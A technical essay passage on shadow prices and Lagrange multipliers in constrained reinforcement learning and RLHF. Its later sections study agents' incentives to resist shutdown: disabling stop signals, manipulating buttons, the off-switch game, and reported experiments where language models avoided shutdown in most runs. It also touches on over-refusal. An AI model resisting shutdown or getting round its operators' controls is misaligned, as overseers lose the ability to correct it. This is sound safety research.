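The approval rule ranks first by average multiplier, and the halting rule ranks first by its multiplier in the worst state. When infeasible states are included, the halting rule ranks first on both measures. If the cap were 100 instead of 1,000, the halting rule's average would be about 1, and the approval rule would again rank first by average. The worst-state ranking is also less reliable in a trained network, because the network probably overestimates the highest multiplier.

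An average is therefore usable only if the operator first removes the infeasible states and weights the rest correctly. Some formulations already multiply $\lambda(s)$ by the probability of starting in $s$. In the approval example, the multipliers would then be 2, 0.25 and 0, and the operator should add them instead of averaging them. The practical algorithms sample states from stored experience and treat each one as a starting state, so one violation can raise the multipliers of many states that lead to it. An average over these samples weights each state by how often the agent visited it. It relates to the value of a typical visited state rather than to reward per episode, and it changes with the mix of old and new experience.

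None of these experiments tested any of these methods for ranking restrictions. Bohez and colleagues came closest to an average weighted by visits when they plotted the mean and spread of $\lambda(s)$ over each training batch, but they used it only to monitor training under a single restriction. Ganai and colleagues gave hard constraints priority over soft ones, but the designer chooses which constraints are hard.

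The multipliers may be more useful for identifying the states where a single restriction reduces reward. An operator could check them with the retraining comparison from the previous section, relaxing the limit for one group of states at a time. In the approval example, one extra unit should add 2 units of reward if it applies only to deployments and 0.25 if it applies only to uploads.

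## Multipliers in language-model training

For a language model, each prompt is a starting state and each token is an action. Most constrained training limits a score averaged over all prompts, so one multiplier applies to both homework questions and requests for weapons. When the restriction concerns harm, the score comes from a second neural network, which makes the multiplier harder to interpret than one for a limit on a robot's speed or torque.

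### A reward model, a cost model and a multiplier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model $R$ learns to score responses so that $\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$ gives the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly.

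*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The two models supply the reward and cost of a CMDP, whose multiplier adjusts during training.

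Dai and colleagues first wrote the restriction as a limit on the cost of every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the stricter version is hard to guarantee. An average lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. According to the cost model, a response with a cost of −3 has a 4.7% chance of being harmful. But a language model also averages −3 if half of its responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 4, which the cost model classifies as harmful.

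Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons, which on the usual Elo scale means that people preferred the final model about 89% of the time. Because both improved, Alpaca-7B was originally far from the best available trade-off, and these results can't be used to estimate a shadow price. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. The best two, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier.

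For the first round, they plot the multiplier against the average cost and report that it became smaller once the model met the limit. Their update rule changes its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C-d).$$

This multiplier can approach zero but never reach it, and it falls more slowly as it shrinks. With the first-round setting of $\alpha=0.01$ and an average cost that stays 1 unit below the limit, a multiplier of 1 falls to 0.5 after about 100 updates, 0.25 after 300 and 0.1 after 900. A restriction can therefore be slack for most of a training run and still have a positive multiplier at the end.

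More recent work has the same difficulty over a shorter run. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adjusts a harm multiplier for only 20 steps, starting from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit, then falls. This shows that the update rule works, but not that the multiplier has settled.

### Scores without a fixed unit

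Unlike a token, the unit of a learned score changes whenever someone retrains the model that produces the score. In principle, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds that people prefer a response by $e$, or about 2.7. In practice, the scale also depends on how consistent the labels are and how strongly training penalizes large scores. Dai and colleagues added such a penalty after the first round.

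Suppose more consistent labels double every cost score. The shadow price per unit of cost halves, as with any change of units, but an operator who keeps the limit at −3 also loosens the restriction. A response that the new cost model scores at −3 would have scored −1.5 before. On the old scale, −1.5 corresponds to an 18% chance of harm, while −3 corresponds to 4.7%.

Differences in the spread of scores can distort a ranking of two harm restrictions by their multipliers when each has its own cost model. If crowdworkers agree more about violence than about privacy, the violence scores will be more spread out. The violence multiplier will be smaller, even if avoiding one harmful response reduces helpfulness by the same amount in both cases. Measuring both restrictions by the share of responses that people judge harmful would give them a common unit.

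The reward score is also only a proxy for helpfulness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) finds that continuing to raise a reward model's score eventually lowers a more trusted "gold" score. Beyond that point, a restriction can have a positive shadow price because relaxing it would raise the reward model's score, even though the responses would get worse.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to stop raising reward scores before text quality declined. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for similarity to a human reply and another for matching its intent. When they maximised either score alone, an average of other text-quality measures first rose and then fell. They used the scores at which this average peaked as targets and trained the model to reach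 them while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2.

Over five training runs per method, two versions of this approach gave better text than training with fixed weights. One required each score to reach at least its target, and the other required it to equal the target. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the text worse. The multipliers helped to tune training. The training objective was closeness to GPT-2, so each multiplier reflects how much closer the model could stay to GPT-2 if the target were lower, rather than a change in helpfulness.

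Moskovitz and colleagues also squash the multipliers into a fixed range. In the version with minimum scores, restriction $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and closeness to GPT-2 gets the remaining weight, $2-w_1-w_2$. The price is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{price}_i=\frac{w_i}{2-w_1-w_2}.$$

If both weights are 0.9, each price is 4.5. If the second weight falls to 0.1, the first price drops to 0.9, although its weight is unchanged. Within a run, the larger weight corresponds to the higher price, but weights can't be compared between runs.

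*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the squashing function used for exact targets also kept multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraints. The paper replaces the function with a cut-off at −1 and 1, so the multipliers cannot show a shadow price above 1.

### The price of leaving the reference model

Most RLHF also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes its own responses than the reference model does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem as

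$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of divergence. Ordinary RLHF often adjusts $\beta$ during training, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that it then effectively acts as a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

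The optimal multiplier for harm is therefore the rate at which reward minus the KL penalty rises as the harm limit is loosened. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the best policy for fixed multipliers has a closed form. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

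We can use this formula to separate the two gains in a made-up example. Suppose the reference model's scores for helpfulness, dangerous advice and rudeness are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two harms are uncorrelated. If each limit is measured from the reference model's average, each harm's multiplier is its correlation with helpfulness, minus $\beta$ times its limit.

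| | Dangerous advice | Rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 0 | −1 |
| Multiplier at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier at $\beta=1$ | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness gained per unit of relaxation | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reverses the ranking of the restrictions by multiplier but doesn't change the helpfulness gained by relaxing each limit. At $\beta=1$, most of the rudeness multiplier comes from a reduction in the KL penalty, because relaxing the limit lets the model stay closer to the reference model. An operator who introduced the KL penalty only to stabilise training should ignore that part and rank the restrictions by the last row.

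Dai and colleagues complicate this further by putting half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost. Apart from an overall scaling factor, their language model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]-\frac{(1+\lambda)\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

At their setting of $\beta=0.1$, the penalty per unit of divergence is 0.1 when $\lambda=1$ and 0.2 when $\lambda=3$. Tightening the harm limit therefore also raises the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Even if the multiplier converges exactly at two different limits, the two values are not slopes of the same curve, because the KL penalty differs between the two problems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) also puts the KL term into both reward and cost when training models on images and text.

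Dai and colleagues also changed the reference model between rounds, using Alpaca-7B in the first round and the previous round's model after that. Because the reward model, cost model and prompts changed too, multipliers from different rounds cannot be compared directly.

### The prompt mix

The price of a harm restriction depends on the mix of training prompts, just as the approval rule's price depended on the mix of assignments. Suppose a helpful answer to a risky prompt has a cost of 6, refusals and answers to ordinary prompts have a cost of −4, and refusing a risky prompt loses 3 units of helpfulness. If a fraction $p$ of prompts is risky, a model that never refuses has an average cost of $10p-4$.

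With a limit of zero, the harm restriction is slack until risky prompts make up 40% of the mix. Above that share, each refusal reduces the cost by 10 and helpfulness by 3, so the price is 0.3. A second restriction with a constant price of 0.1 would rank above the harm restriction at 39% risky prompts and below it at 41%. The value gap rises much more gradually, from 0 at 40% to 0.03 at 41% and 0.3 at 50%.

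Ordinary prompts make risky ones rarer here, and each also adds a credit of 4 that can offset harmful answers. A cost of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other would remove that credit, but not the dependence on how common risky prompts are.

Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts before each round. After the first round, their model handled most of the existing safety prompts well, so researchers attacked it to find new prompts that still produced harmful responses. Selecting difficult prompts makes sense for training, but the multiplier then reflects that selection. Users may send far fewer risky prompts, and the multiplier for their mix could be zero.

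### Length, spending and latency

Length is easier to price because tokens don't depend on a cost model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems within an average budget of $B$ tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the penalty for a response of length $L$ is

$$\lambda\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{L-B}{B}\Big\}.$$

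The penalty is therefore $\lambda/B$ of a correct answer for each token above the budget and zero for each token below it. Liu and colleagues clipped the penalty this way because penalizing every token made responses collapse to extremely short, useless text. But the restriction applies to the average length, so every token should carry the same penalty. Under the clipped penalty, long responses shrink until another token is worth $\lambda/B$, while short ones can grow until another token is worth nothing. If extra tokens have diminishing returns, the true shadow price lies between these two values, and $\lambda/B$ tends to overstate it.

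Liu and colleagues prove that clipping loses at most $B/L_{\max}$ in reward, where $B$ is the budget and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 during training, the bound allows a loss of about 50 percentage points of accuracy. They acknowledge that the bound is often loose, and the measured loss was far smaller. The model trained with this budget averaged 50.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.1% before training, and used 52% fewer tokens.

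The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also weakens the link between multiplier and price. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average penalised reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses are correct, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Doubling $\lambda$ then doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the training signal stays the same. On a prompt that the model always solves, a multiplier of 0.01 shortens responses as strongly as one of 0.3, provided some exceed the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) omits this normalisation because it doesn't preserve the gradient of the penalised objective.

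That paper trains agents whose actions draw on a spending budget, with a separate multiplier for each budget size. The multiplier for budget $b$ rises when the agent overspends in more than a fraction $\delta$ of episodes and falls when it overspends in fewer. If the multiplier settles above zero and below its cap, the agent therefore overspends in exactly a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. The multiplier measures how much reward the agent would gain per unit increase in $\delta$, with the budget held fixed. An operator deciding whether to raise the budget from 10 to 11 has to compare the rewards at those two budgets instead.

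*Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a controller that decides how many answers to sample and in how many rounds, which determines the latency. The paper interprets its two penalties as dual variables, but the designer sets them in advance. If the controller is optimal, each penalty is a valid shadow price, but only for a limit equal to the controller's resulting average use.

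### Accuracy per edge, step or token

*CLAUSE* claims most explicitly that trained multipliers are prices. In its system, three small controllers search a knowledge graph, a network of facts, to help a fixed language model answer questions. The first adds and removes edges, the second follows paths, and the third selects text for the language model to read.

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns $J^*(\beta)$, the highest expected reward under the budgets $\beta$. (Here $\beta$ is the list of edge, step and token budgets, not the KL coefficient.) Under "standard regularity", it states that

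$$\frac{\partial J^*(\beta)}{\partial\beta_k}=\lambda_k^* ,$$

so each optimal multiplier is the accuracy gained per extra edge edit, step or token. The proof is a two-line sketch that appeals to the envelope theorem and refers to an appendix on convergence.

The appendix lists six assumptions. Rewards and costs are bounded, and the penalised objective is smooth in the policy's parameters. Gradient estimates become unbiased over time and have bounded variance. Step sizes shrink at suitable rates, with the multipliers moving more slowly than the policy. The training algorithm's limit on each policy update introduces only a small bias.

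All six concern whether training converges, and none guarantees that the derivative in the proposition exists. It doesn't exist at a kink, and kinks are likely here because an extra edge may be useless without a step to follow it and tokens to describe it. Tasks that need both an unapproved action and a network request have the same problem.

The convergence proof has a gap too. It shows that the policy approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective, where small changes bring no improvement. The next step, which concerns the multipliers, assumes that this point is the global maximum. If the policy stops at a poor stationary point, the multipliers can converge to values that are not optimal.

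The experiment with the multipliers used the MetaQA question set, with an edge budget of 0.5 and a latency budget of 0.7 in normalised units. The system met its constraints in 34% of cases, compared with 12% for the same kind of training without multipliers. The paper reports a multiplier of 0.004, compared with 0.001 for a competing method, and presents the higher value as a sign of stronger constraint learning. It gives only one value for its own method, which has three multipliers.

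The average latency was 0.738, still above the limit of 0.7, so the latency multiplier had not settled. The paper doesn't compare any multiplier with the accuracy gained by relaxing a budget. Its ablations are the closest evidence. Removing the multipliers increased edge use by 28% but reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, although loosening a restriction should not lower the best achievable accuracy. As with the Ant robot's lower returns at a looser limit, this difference reflects how well the controllers trained.

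Testing a shadow price of 0.004 by slightly relaxing the constraint would also be impractical. If a correct answer earns 1, raising a budget from 0.5 to 0.6 should increase accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. With 10,000 test questions for each budget, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

### Reported multipliers and validated prices

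The table shows what each paper reports about its multipliers and which of its results could help to validate them as prices.

| Work | Restriction | Multiplier | Results at other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Harm score | Path in the first round | None with the same models and prompts |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Two text scores | Bounded weights that tune training | Text quality with targets 10% higher and lower |
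| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* | Harm score | Path over 20 steps | Helpfulness and harmlessness at several limits |
| Liu and colleagues | Length | Paths at four budgets | Accuracy and length at the same budgets |
| *CLAUSE* | Edges, steps and tokens | One value, 0.004 | Accuracy without multipliers |

Liu and colleagues come closest to having the necessary data. Their main text plots the multiplier at each budget and lists the accuracy separately, without comparing the two. The accuracy figures give these slopes:

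| Budgets compared | Extra tokens used | Accuracy gained (points) | Points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,500 | 476 | 1.28 | 0.27 |
| 1,500 and 1,750 | 291 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1,750 and 2,000 | 52 | 1.17 | 2.25 |

A slope of 0.27 points per 100 tokens corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.04 at a budget of 1,500. The last slope is eight times as steep, but an exact shadow price can't rise as the budget loosens. About three quarters of the accuracy gain behind that last slope comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the gain may be noise.

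The test problems are also a different mix from the training problems. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 used 1,556 tokens per answer on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 3,976 on the harder AIME. Its average over a mix of the two would stay within the budget only if AIME problems made up less than about 18% of the mix. Applying the retraining comparison described for robots to this model would require using the training mix. It would also require leaving out the clipping and the GRPO normalisation, so that the multiplier equals the actual penalty per token.

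## What a price implies about an agent's incentive to avoid a restriction

An optimal multiplier of 4 per unapproved step means that the best attainable reward rises by 4 when the operator allows one more such step. The multiplier describes the optimisation problem, and whether an agent trained on that problem would try to get the limit raised also depends on the agent's goals and options.

Even during training, the multiplier need not equal the agent's penalty. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* gives each spending budget its own multiplier, and when all budgets are equally likely, the penalty for overspending is the multiplier times the number of budgets. After training, nobody subtracts the penalty, and the policy is just a rule for choosing actions. The multiplier describes the agent's attitude toward the limit only if the agent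 still chooses actions for the reward they bring, can predict how much reward a looser limit would add, and has some way to loosen it. Thorstad writes that an agent may also have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that give it reason not to avoid shutdown.

### Three agents under one restriction

In the approval example from the section on theorems, an agent that always asks earns 100, the restricted optimum at a limit of 4 is 116, and the optimum without a limit is 145. The shadow price is 4, and the gap between the two optima is 29.

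A charged agent maximises reward minus 4 per unapproved step. It has no limit, so it would give up nothing to have one raised, but it would gain from a lower charge. An unapproved deployment step earns it 9 − 4 = 5, the same as asking, so its best penalised total is 100. Without the charge that total would be 145, so the agent would give up as much as 45 to have the charge abolished. In general, this amount is the gap plus $\lambda^* d$ (here 29 + 16), because the agent is charged even for the four steps that the limit would allow without penalty.

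An agent maximises reward within a fixed limit on its steps. One extra step would increase its reward by 4, and removing the limit would increase it by 29. But none of its actions affects the limit, so the agent has no reason to give up any reward to try to change it.

The third agent can change the limit. If it gives up reward $x$ to change the limit from $d$ to $d'$, it earns $V(d')-x$, so it gains whenever $x<V(d')-V(d)$. For a small relaxation, this difference is about the shadow price times the size of the relaxation. For removal, it is the gap between the optimal value without the limit and $V(d)$.

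| Agent | Most it would give up for one more unapproved step | Most it would give up to remove the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Charged 4 per step | 0 | 45 |
| Limited to 4 steps | 0 (has no way to change the limit) | 0 (has no way to change the limit) |
| Able to change the limit | 4 | 29 |

An agent that is penalized for each violation can behave identically to one that has a limit on violations. *UtilityBench* (2026), which scores language models on when to answer and when to refuse, proves that a limit on unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each one. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $L$, and refusing an answerable question earns 0 before the penalty. With $L=4$ and no penalty, a model facing an answerable question should answer if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 60%. But if the questions become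 harder, the penalized model keeps its threshold and refuses more often, while the limited model has to lower its threshold to stay within the limit.

Ranking restrictions by price can be misleading when an agent can remove a rule entirely. The office agent from the section on exact calculations would give up more to remove its network limit than its approval limit, although the approval limit has the higher price. If every task needs both permissions, an operator who checks the rules one at a time would miss the agent's incentive to remove both.

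The incentive also depends on timing. Under the halting rule, a rare stop signal reduces the agent's reward by 50. At the start of an episode, the agent would give up at most 0.05 (the gap) to disable the signal for that episode. Once the signal has arrived, it would give up as much as 50 (the price) to cancel it. If the agent could disable the signal permanently and valued every episode equally, the 0.05 would add up over all later episodes. An agent that maximises reward only within the current episode would ignore those later gains.

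### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, modelled an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Suppose normal operation is worth $v$ to the agent and shutting down after a press is worth $h$. An action that lowers the probability of a press from $p$ to $p'$, but costs $\chi$ in normal operation, is worthwhile if

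$$(p-p')(v-h)>(1-p')\,\chi .$$

Their Theorem 1 states that the agent will take such an action if $h$ is low enough. With the stop-signal figures, $v-h$ is 50, which corresponds to the price. Lowering $p$ from 0.001 to zero is then worthwhile at any cost below 0.05, which corresponds to the gap.

But the designer chooses $h$. If $h$ equals $v$, the agent has no incentive to prevent a press, although the operator still loses 50 units of normal reward from each press. The shadow price and the gap stay the same because both are measured in normal reward. If $h$ is higher than $v$, Theorem 2 shows that the agent may give up reward to get its button pressed. Multipliers can't be negative, so they can't represent this incentive.

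Utility indifference keeps the two outcomes equally valuable whatever the agent does first. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, started from an AI that might seize the detonator meant to destroy it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its shutdown utility $U_S$ plus a correction after a press. For a first action $a$, the correction is

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a],$$

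where $U_N$ is its normal utility. The agent then gives up no normal utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press (Theorem 4). It also gives up none to make sure that systems it builds obey the button (Theorem 6). If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a trivial delay to make the machines stop on command.

An indifferent agent can still have a strong incentive to control when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can build a device that presses the button on tails. Because the agent evaluates each action by its expected normal utility given no press, it values building the device at 10 and watching at 5, so it would give up almost 5 to build it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to construct agents that meet all five of Soares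 and colleagues' requirements, but it also cites a later case of an agent that provably meets them and is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

In a related theorem that Thorstad discusses, Elliott Thornley shows that if an agent prefers what it expects without a button press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. The theorem gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. In the stop-signal example, an aversion to tampering worth more than 0.05 per episode would cancel the incentive.

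### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot a different goal. It tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Acting is worth $U$ to the human, and being off is worth 0. If the human allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to the human is

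$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

Like a gap, $\Delta$ is a difference between two total values. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%, for an average of 7. A human who always decides correctly raises the average to 9, so $\Delta$ is 2. The table shows the effect of different rates of human error and compares this robot with one that is certain the action is worth 7.

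| Human error rate | $\Delta$ for the uncertain robot | $\Delta$ for the certain robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 30% | −1.3 | −2.1 |

At a 30% error rate, a rule against bypassing the human has a gap of 1.3 for the uncertain robot, which is also the most it would give up to disable the switch. The shadow price is also 1.3 per bypass, because the reward rises linearly as the limit on the probability of a bypass goes from 0 to 1. At a 10% error rate, the uncertain robot would give up as much as 0.9 to keep the switch. Its shadow price and gap are both zero, as they would be for an indifferent robot, so neither measures the benefit of oversight.

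An operator who gives every permitted action its average reward of 7 would calculate a positive price of 0.7 at the 10% error rate, even if the real robot is uncertain and has an incentive to keep the switch. This is because the calculation leaves out the information that the human's decision carries about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, with normally distributed beliefs and a human who errs mostly on unimportant decisions, more uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer and more human error weakens it. For example, they say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

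### Safe interruptibility

An agent may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although the operator wants it to go out.

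Their definition of safe interruptibility requires the agent to learn, in the long run, the behaviour that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.5, the best route earns 2 without interruptions. If the probability of an interruption on that route is at least 0.5, the route earns at most 1.75. An alternative that avoids interruptions earns 1.8, so an agent that optimises with interruptions in mind takes it, and earns 0.2 less than the best route would earn without interruptions.

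However, the marginal price is zero, because the agent still takes the alternative and earns 1.8 if the interruption probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The value starts to rise only at some lower probability. Concavity rules out a flat section followed by a rise under a limit on expected cost, but an interruption probability is part of how the agent's actions work, not a limit on a cost. An operator who looked only at the marginal price would conclude that the agent had no incentive to avoid interruptions, even though it was already avoiding them completely.

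A safely interruptible agent still takes the best route and earns at most 1.75. It loses at least 0.25 to interruptions, more than the agent that avoids them loses, but it does not learn to avoid them. Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update uses the best available next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the action that follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless the designer changes that step. The proofs require that the agent never stop exploring and that the probability of interruption approach 1 only gradually. Many of the robot experiments used PPO, a policy-search method, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible.

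### A finite price or strict priority

A finite price lets an operator compare restrictions, relax those that lose the most reward per unit of harm prevented, and accept small risks. Lexicographic priority puts the restriction first, so no amount of reward justifies violating it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that no finite price on disobedience can guarantee that an agent obeys a shutdown command. An agent that gets a bonus of 60 for obeying will obey if disobeying would gain it 50 on one task, but not if it would gain 100 on two. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus, and an infinite bonus makes every obedient action infinitely good, so the agent can't choose between them. The paper's solution is to score compliance and task performance separately and to compare task performance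 only when compliance is equal.

Soares and colleagues also object that if an agent has an incentive to manipulate its programmers, a penalty for manipulation encourages it to search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Strict priority doesn't fully answer this objection, because someone still has to define compliance.

The strongest argument for a finite price is based on risk. If avoiding violations takes strict priority over reward, an agent must accept any loss of reward for even the smallest reduction in the probability of a violation. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would use valuable resources to check it repeatedly.

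Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown command is clearer than most moral rules, and that the operator only has to ensure that something can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. In their model, it is certain whether each action complies, so many actions tie on compliance and task performance decides between them. If each action slightly changed the chance that a later halt would work, exact ties would be rare and task performance would hardly ever matter.

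When the possible gains are bounded, the two approaches can lead to the same behaviour. In the stop-signal example, an agent penalised more than 50 per ignored signal always obeys, as does one that gives obedience strict priority. The disagreement is largely about whether a designer can know that bound. An agent with strict priority would refuse a million units for one violation, but the shadow price would still be 50 because it measures what the operator loses through the prohibition.

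*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies on such a bound. The agent adds up five weighted scores, for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the weights are finite, and large enough that the agent loses more by acting without waiting for the human than it could gain on the other scores. For a single decision, this works like a penalty set above the highest possible shadow price.

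The guarantee for repeated decisions is much narrower. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ includes the sum of the four safety weights. The third margin is smaller than the smallest safety weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The agent would then value a reward two steps away at most at little more than 1% of an immediate one. If an agent plans further ahead, future rewards add up and the finite weights no longer guarantee obedience, much as in Benavoli and colleagues' example with several tasks.

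Giving strict priority to obeying a command also leaves an agent with an incentive to prevent the command. An agent that always halts on a signal complies perfectly whether or not a signal arrives. If halting loses 50 units of task reward, the agent would still give up as much as 0.05 per episode to stop signals from arriving. Benavoli and colleagues don't model decisions over time, and they note that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. Nayebi addresses this problem directly with separate scores for keeping the switch working and for telling the truth.

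Nayebi also offers a graded model of oversight, in which a meter between 0 and 1 records how much control humans have lost. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer assigns. But the rule is not graded, because a corrigible agent may not raise the expected reading any more than it would by doing nothing. Limiting the total rise instead would give a CMDP with a shadow price in reward per unit of control lost. Nayebi's bound on the meter is also very loose, since it allows a 99.6% chance that the reading exceeds 0.9 over 100 rounds of safe behaviour.

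In Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, the agent has to obey requests only in specified circumstances. An operator could give halting strict priority in those circumstances and use finite prices for approvals and network access elsewhere.

### Multipliers and observed behaviour

Two literature searches found no study that both measured multipliers for operator restrictions, such as approval or halting rules, and compared them with what an agent would do to avoid those restrictions. *CLAUSE* interprets its multipliers as prices, but its restrictions are resource budgets that its agents can't change.

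Shutdown experiments have the opposite limitation, because they measure behaviour but not the shadow price. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The models had the same problems left to solve under every instruction, so the value of finishing them can't by itself explain why the rates changed.

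A direct test would let an agent give up a known amount of reward to remove a limit, and would also offer a dummy action that forfeits the same amount but changes nothing else. In the approval example at a limit of 4, a reward-maximising agent should give up 25 to remove the limit but not 35, because removal raises the attainable reward by 29. Extrapolating from the shadow price would wrongly predict that it accepts both. The test shows whether the agent applies what it has learned to the restriction itself only if the option first appears after training, since an option available during training shows only whether the agent has learned to maximise reward.
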